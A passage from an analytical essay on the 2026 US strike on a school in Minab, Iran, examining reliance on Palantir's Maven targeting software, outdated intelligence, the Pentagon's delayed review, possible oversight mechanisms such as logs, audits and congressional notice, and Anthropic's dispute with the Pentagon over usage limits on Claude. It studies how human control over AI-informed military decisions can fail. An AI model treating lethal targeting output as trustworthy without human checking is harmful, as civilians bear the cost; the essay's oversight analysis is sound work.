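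In September, Bloomberg reported more details of the unreleased review, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the review, cited by Bloomberg, blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

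These accounts seem to conflict with Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, whose sources rejected the early speculation that AI had picked the school by mistake. But they could all be true if some people failed to update the record and others then trusted Maven's output without checking how old the record was. In that case, Minab would resemble the version of the flour warehouse strike in which the software correctly processes an old picture. Palantir could be right that its program had no fault even if investigators are right that officers relied on it too much.

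Software could still have made the old mistake more dangerous. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike but can amplify existing failures. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". An analyst who spends five minutes on a target instead of an hour would have less time to notice signs of civilian use, such as a playground at a supposed barracks.

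The military made similar mistakes before Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

### Who learned what, and when

Journalists and outside investigators supplied most of the dates in the table below. CNN reported in July on how the inquiry had stalled. Egypt Independent carried the story, and The Jerusalem Post summarised it in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the campaigning website Crust News, relays a Bloomberg story about the delay.

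| Date | What happened | Who learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | An analyst identified the building as a school | Some intelligence staff, but not those who developed targets | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 28 February 2026 | US personnel reportedly knew within hours that the target was a school | People inside the military | IBTimes UK |
| 7–8 March | Trump blamed Iran, and Bellingcat authenticated the Tomahawk video | The public | ProPublica |
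| 11 March | The press reported the preliminary finding of US responsibility | The public, including members of Congress who had no briefing | The New York Times |
| April | Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM | The command that ran the campaign | Egypt Independent |
| Late June | Trump said he hadn't read the report | The president had at least heard of it | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| September | Bloomberg described the review's findings | The public | IBTimes UK |
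| 15 October | Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers would hold the report until after the elections of 3 November | The public | Crust News |
| 26 November | The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings | Nobody new | O'Connor |

The Pentagon still hadn't published them by early December, nine months after the strike. In 2021, it accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month. Minab may be harder to explain because the mistakes went back years and involved several agencies, which is the reason one official gave CNN for the delay. But if old intelligence was the problem, the obvious next step was the standard intelligence review, which CNN found the Pentagon hadn't ordered by early July. Another official told CNN that "CENTCOM locked down the investigation, blocked anyone from looking into it".

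Little is publicly known about what the president knew. Officials may have briefed him in private, and his public statements may not reflect what they told him. Still, no published rule required anyone to tell him by a set date that U.S. forces had probably hit a school. He blamed Iran a week after the strike, when people in the military already had evidence suggesting that U.S. forces were responsible.

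Members of Congress mostly asked for information in letters. Six Democratic senators wrote in March, and more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes. On 13 July, lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the Democratic senators in this demand, gave the administration a week to release them (ARY News, *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded*, 2026). The deadline was not legally binding, and the Pentagon did not meet it.

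At least one Republican shared the complaint. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. Rounds sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, so he would probably have received any full account given to senators in secret.

On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI informs (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then, CENTCOM had known the findings on Minab for about five months. The press first published a detailed account of them a few days after the hearing, too late for members to ask the witnesses about it.

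Outside investigators were also faster than the Pentagon. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and said the school was "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. The Pentagon could have answered the report with evidence from its own inquiry, but kept that evidence secret.

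### What each mechanism would have shown

The table assumes that each mechanism had existed before the war and that officials had followed it.

| Mechanism | What it would have shown | To whom | Before or after the strike | Effect on the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | CENTCOM used Maven to rank targets | Pentagon leaders, perhaps Congress | Before | None |
| Log | Age of the record, warnings on the screen, time spent checking | Investigators | After | None |
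| Incident reports | The analyst's discovery and other known gaps in the data | Officials who could correct them | Before | Could have prevented it |
| Review of the tool | Whether Maven flags old records and civilian buildings | Senior Pentagon officials | Before | None under current rules |
| Presidential approval | General benefits and risks of Maven | The president | Before | Probably none |
| Notice to Congress | A strike had probably hit a school | Committees | After | None |
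| Consent of Congress | Maven's purpose and proposed limits | Members | Before | Probably none |
| Audit | How many target records were out of date | The auditor, then Congress | Before, if the auditor checked the data | Could have prevented it |

**Records.** An inventory would have revealed little, because Maven was already the Pentagon's best-known AI system. A good log would have been much more useful after the strike. It could show whether Maven displayed the date of the DIA's record, whether the officer saw any warning, and whether a language model summarised the file. Investigators may have such a log, and it might settle the dispute between Palantir and the unnamed officials.

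The best chance to save the school came when the analyst recognised it. He reported a dangerous error, but apparently nobody was required to correct the target database and confirm the correction. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, names the missed note and systems that didn't exchange information as the two central failures. A reporting rule would have helped if it had made one official responsible for closing each report. The House's proposed programme for AI incidents might not have covered this one, because the error was in intelligence data, not in an AI system.

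Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that staff there also knew the "no-strike" list of schools, hospitals and other protected places was out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating the list, and more reports about the list would have achieved little without the people to fix it.

**Review.** Directive 3000.09 didn't cover Maven. Extending it might not have helped, because ordinary tests measure whether software recognises objects. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow, according to Wilbanks and Chappell. But a system that recognised every tank could still have sent a missile to a school that its database listed as a naval building.

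As a better test, Wilbanks and Chappell want reviewers to check whether targeting software can identify civilians and protected buildings and help operators reduce the risk to them. Testers could put 50 former military buildings that are now schools or clinics into a list of 1,000 targets, with their old descriptions still attached, and count how many the software flagged. If it flagged none, officials would know before a war that someone had to check for such buildings.

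They also find that none of the Senate bills systematically requires assessments of civilian harm from AI before deployment, or addresses reviews after a strike. Most focus on the final decision to use force, but the error at Minab arose years earlier, when analysts developed the target. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon, before waiving its limits on autonomous weapons, to show that a system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. That comparison wouldn't reveal an error like the one at Minab, because an operator who used the same outdated database would make the same mistake.

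**Presidential approval.** Suppose President Trump had signed an AI determination for Maven before the war. A statement that Maven's benefits outweighed its risks would have changed nothing. He might have ordered a check if the document had said that 1% of target records described sites that had since changed, but someone would have had to measure that rate first. Signing the determination also wouldn't have required him to read the report on Minab afterwards.

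Telling Congress about Maven before the war would have added little, because the committees already knew about it. Congress could only have been notified of the strike afterwards, and the existing 48-hour notices don't have to mention software or list the dead. If a law had required notice within 48 hours of credible evidence that a strike had hit a school, the committees could have learned of it by about 2 March. That would have been nine days before newspapers published the preliminary finding, and also before the president blamed Iran.

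**Consent.** Congress would probably have approved Maven, and members voting on the software would have had no reason to discuss one building in Minab. Conditions on the approval might have mattered more. In March 2026, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson revealed that the military had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. An approval limited to operations against individual terrorists wouldn't have covered a war with 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon would have had to return to Congress, where members could have asked how it would check so many targets.

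**Audit.** Judging by its title, the inspector general's secret evaluation covered how an intelligence agency had adopted Maven. An audit of the target list would have been more useful. If 1% of the 13,000 entries were out of date, a random sample of 300 would very probably have included an outdated entry, but would have had only a 2.3% chance of including the school. So the audit would probably have saved the school only if the outdated entries it found had led the Pentagon to recheck the rest.

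Checking every entry near a civilian building would have worked better. Software could compare 13,000 coordinates with public maps of schools and hospitals in minutes. If 2% were close to one, analysts would have 260 sites to examine. At half an hour each, that is 130 hours of work, or about four days for four people. AP's journalists used satellite images and public maps to find the school and the base, so this check had a good chance of catching the error. It would also have been a sensible use of AI. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

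The speed of the campaign may not have been the main obstacle. Planners had presumably chosen the first morning's targets well before the war, so staff could have examined many of them in advance. Speed probably mattered more in the following weeks, when planners needed new targets every day.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the company's terms of use restricted what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping two of the restrictions, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for anything lawful, and argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate.

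When Anthropic refused to give way in February, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government normally uses this label for products that a foreign adversary might sabotage, and it can shut a supplier out of defence work. Hegseth announced the decision the day before the war began, and Trump told agencies to phase out Claude the same day. The Pentagon signed a contract with a competitor, OpenAI. Claude was still running on classified networks, so American forces used it when they went to war.

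Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. She found it likely that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, so the company remained barred from Pentagon contracts.

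Anthropic's two limits would almost certainly not have prevented the strike on Minab. A person approved the targets, so Maven wasn't a fully autonomous weapon, and the people in the school weren't Americans under surveillance. The Pentagon could have accepted both limits and still used Claude to help develop the target list. An article in Just Security argues that the attention to autonomous weapons during the dispute left little room to discuss how military AI could protect civilians.

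But members of Congress learned from the dispute which uses of AI the Pentagon refused to rule out by contract. No law had required anyone to tell them. Slotkin's March bill would restrict both uses and nuclear launch by AI, and the Senate's defence bill adopted all three limits without her waiver, according to Wilbanks and Chappell. The debate over these limits started because the dispute was public. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, most members might never have heard of them.

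### What companies, courts, staff and the press can reveal

A company knows what it sold and on what terms, but it may not know how the customer used it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. His answer is believable because the military runs Claude on classified networks and doesn't have to show Anthropic its target files. It also means that the source who told Channel 4 News that Claude didn't draw up target lists was probably describing the model's general role and couldn't vouch for this strike.

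Companies also have reasons to say little. Palantir may be right about its software, but it would lose a great deal if it were wrong. In March, while investigators were still examining the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. A supplier's statement that there is "no evidence" of a fault means little until someone outside the company can see the logs.

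Courts can get statements under oath, but only about matters that affect the case. The government disclosed Grok's role in a lawsuit over one of xAI's data centres to show that the company's work was important to national security (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). That gave it a reason to tell the court how many targets Grok had helped to strike, but not how many of those targets were mistakes. The judge in Anthropic's case had to decide whether the government had retaliated against the company, which didn't require asking what Claude did in Iran. The government can also ask a court to keep military secrets out of a case.

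Staff know much more. An analyst recognised the school, people at the civilian protection centre knew about the old no-strike list, and officials inside the inquiry described its findings to reporters. But the officials who spoke to reporters risked their careers and possibly prosecution, and they chose what to disclose. Intelligence employees can lawfully take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but an analyst who has corrected the entry for one building in a file of thousands would have no reason to think the matter was urgent.

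Most of what the public knows about Minab comes from reporters and outside researchers, who revealed the Tomahawk video, the old database, the analyst's note, the staff cuts and the political reason for the delay. On the record, the Pentagon has said that it was investigating, that the case was complex and that it would release the findings at some point. Some early stories wrongly blamed an AI model for choosing the school, and reported death tolls ranged from about 150 to more than 175. A committee with the right to see the log could have quickly resolved some of these contradictions.

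Such sources can't replace a legal duty, because nobody has to provide the information by a particular date or include the embarrassing parts. The public learned of Maven's part in the Baghdadi operation from a book, more than six years later. No deadline prevented the Pentagon from holding back the Minab report until after an election. If the Pentagon had been required to give the committees the findings within, say, 90 days, with a list of anything still unknown, they would have had a preliminary report by the end of May.

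Unofficial sources reveal even less about intelligence work. The strike on Minab left missile fragments, graves and a video that outsiders could check remotely. If NSA software had ranked an important phone call too low, the error would have left no such evidence. Neither the supplier nor a court would have known about the call, and the analysts who might have told a reporter would never have heard it.
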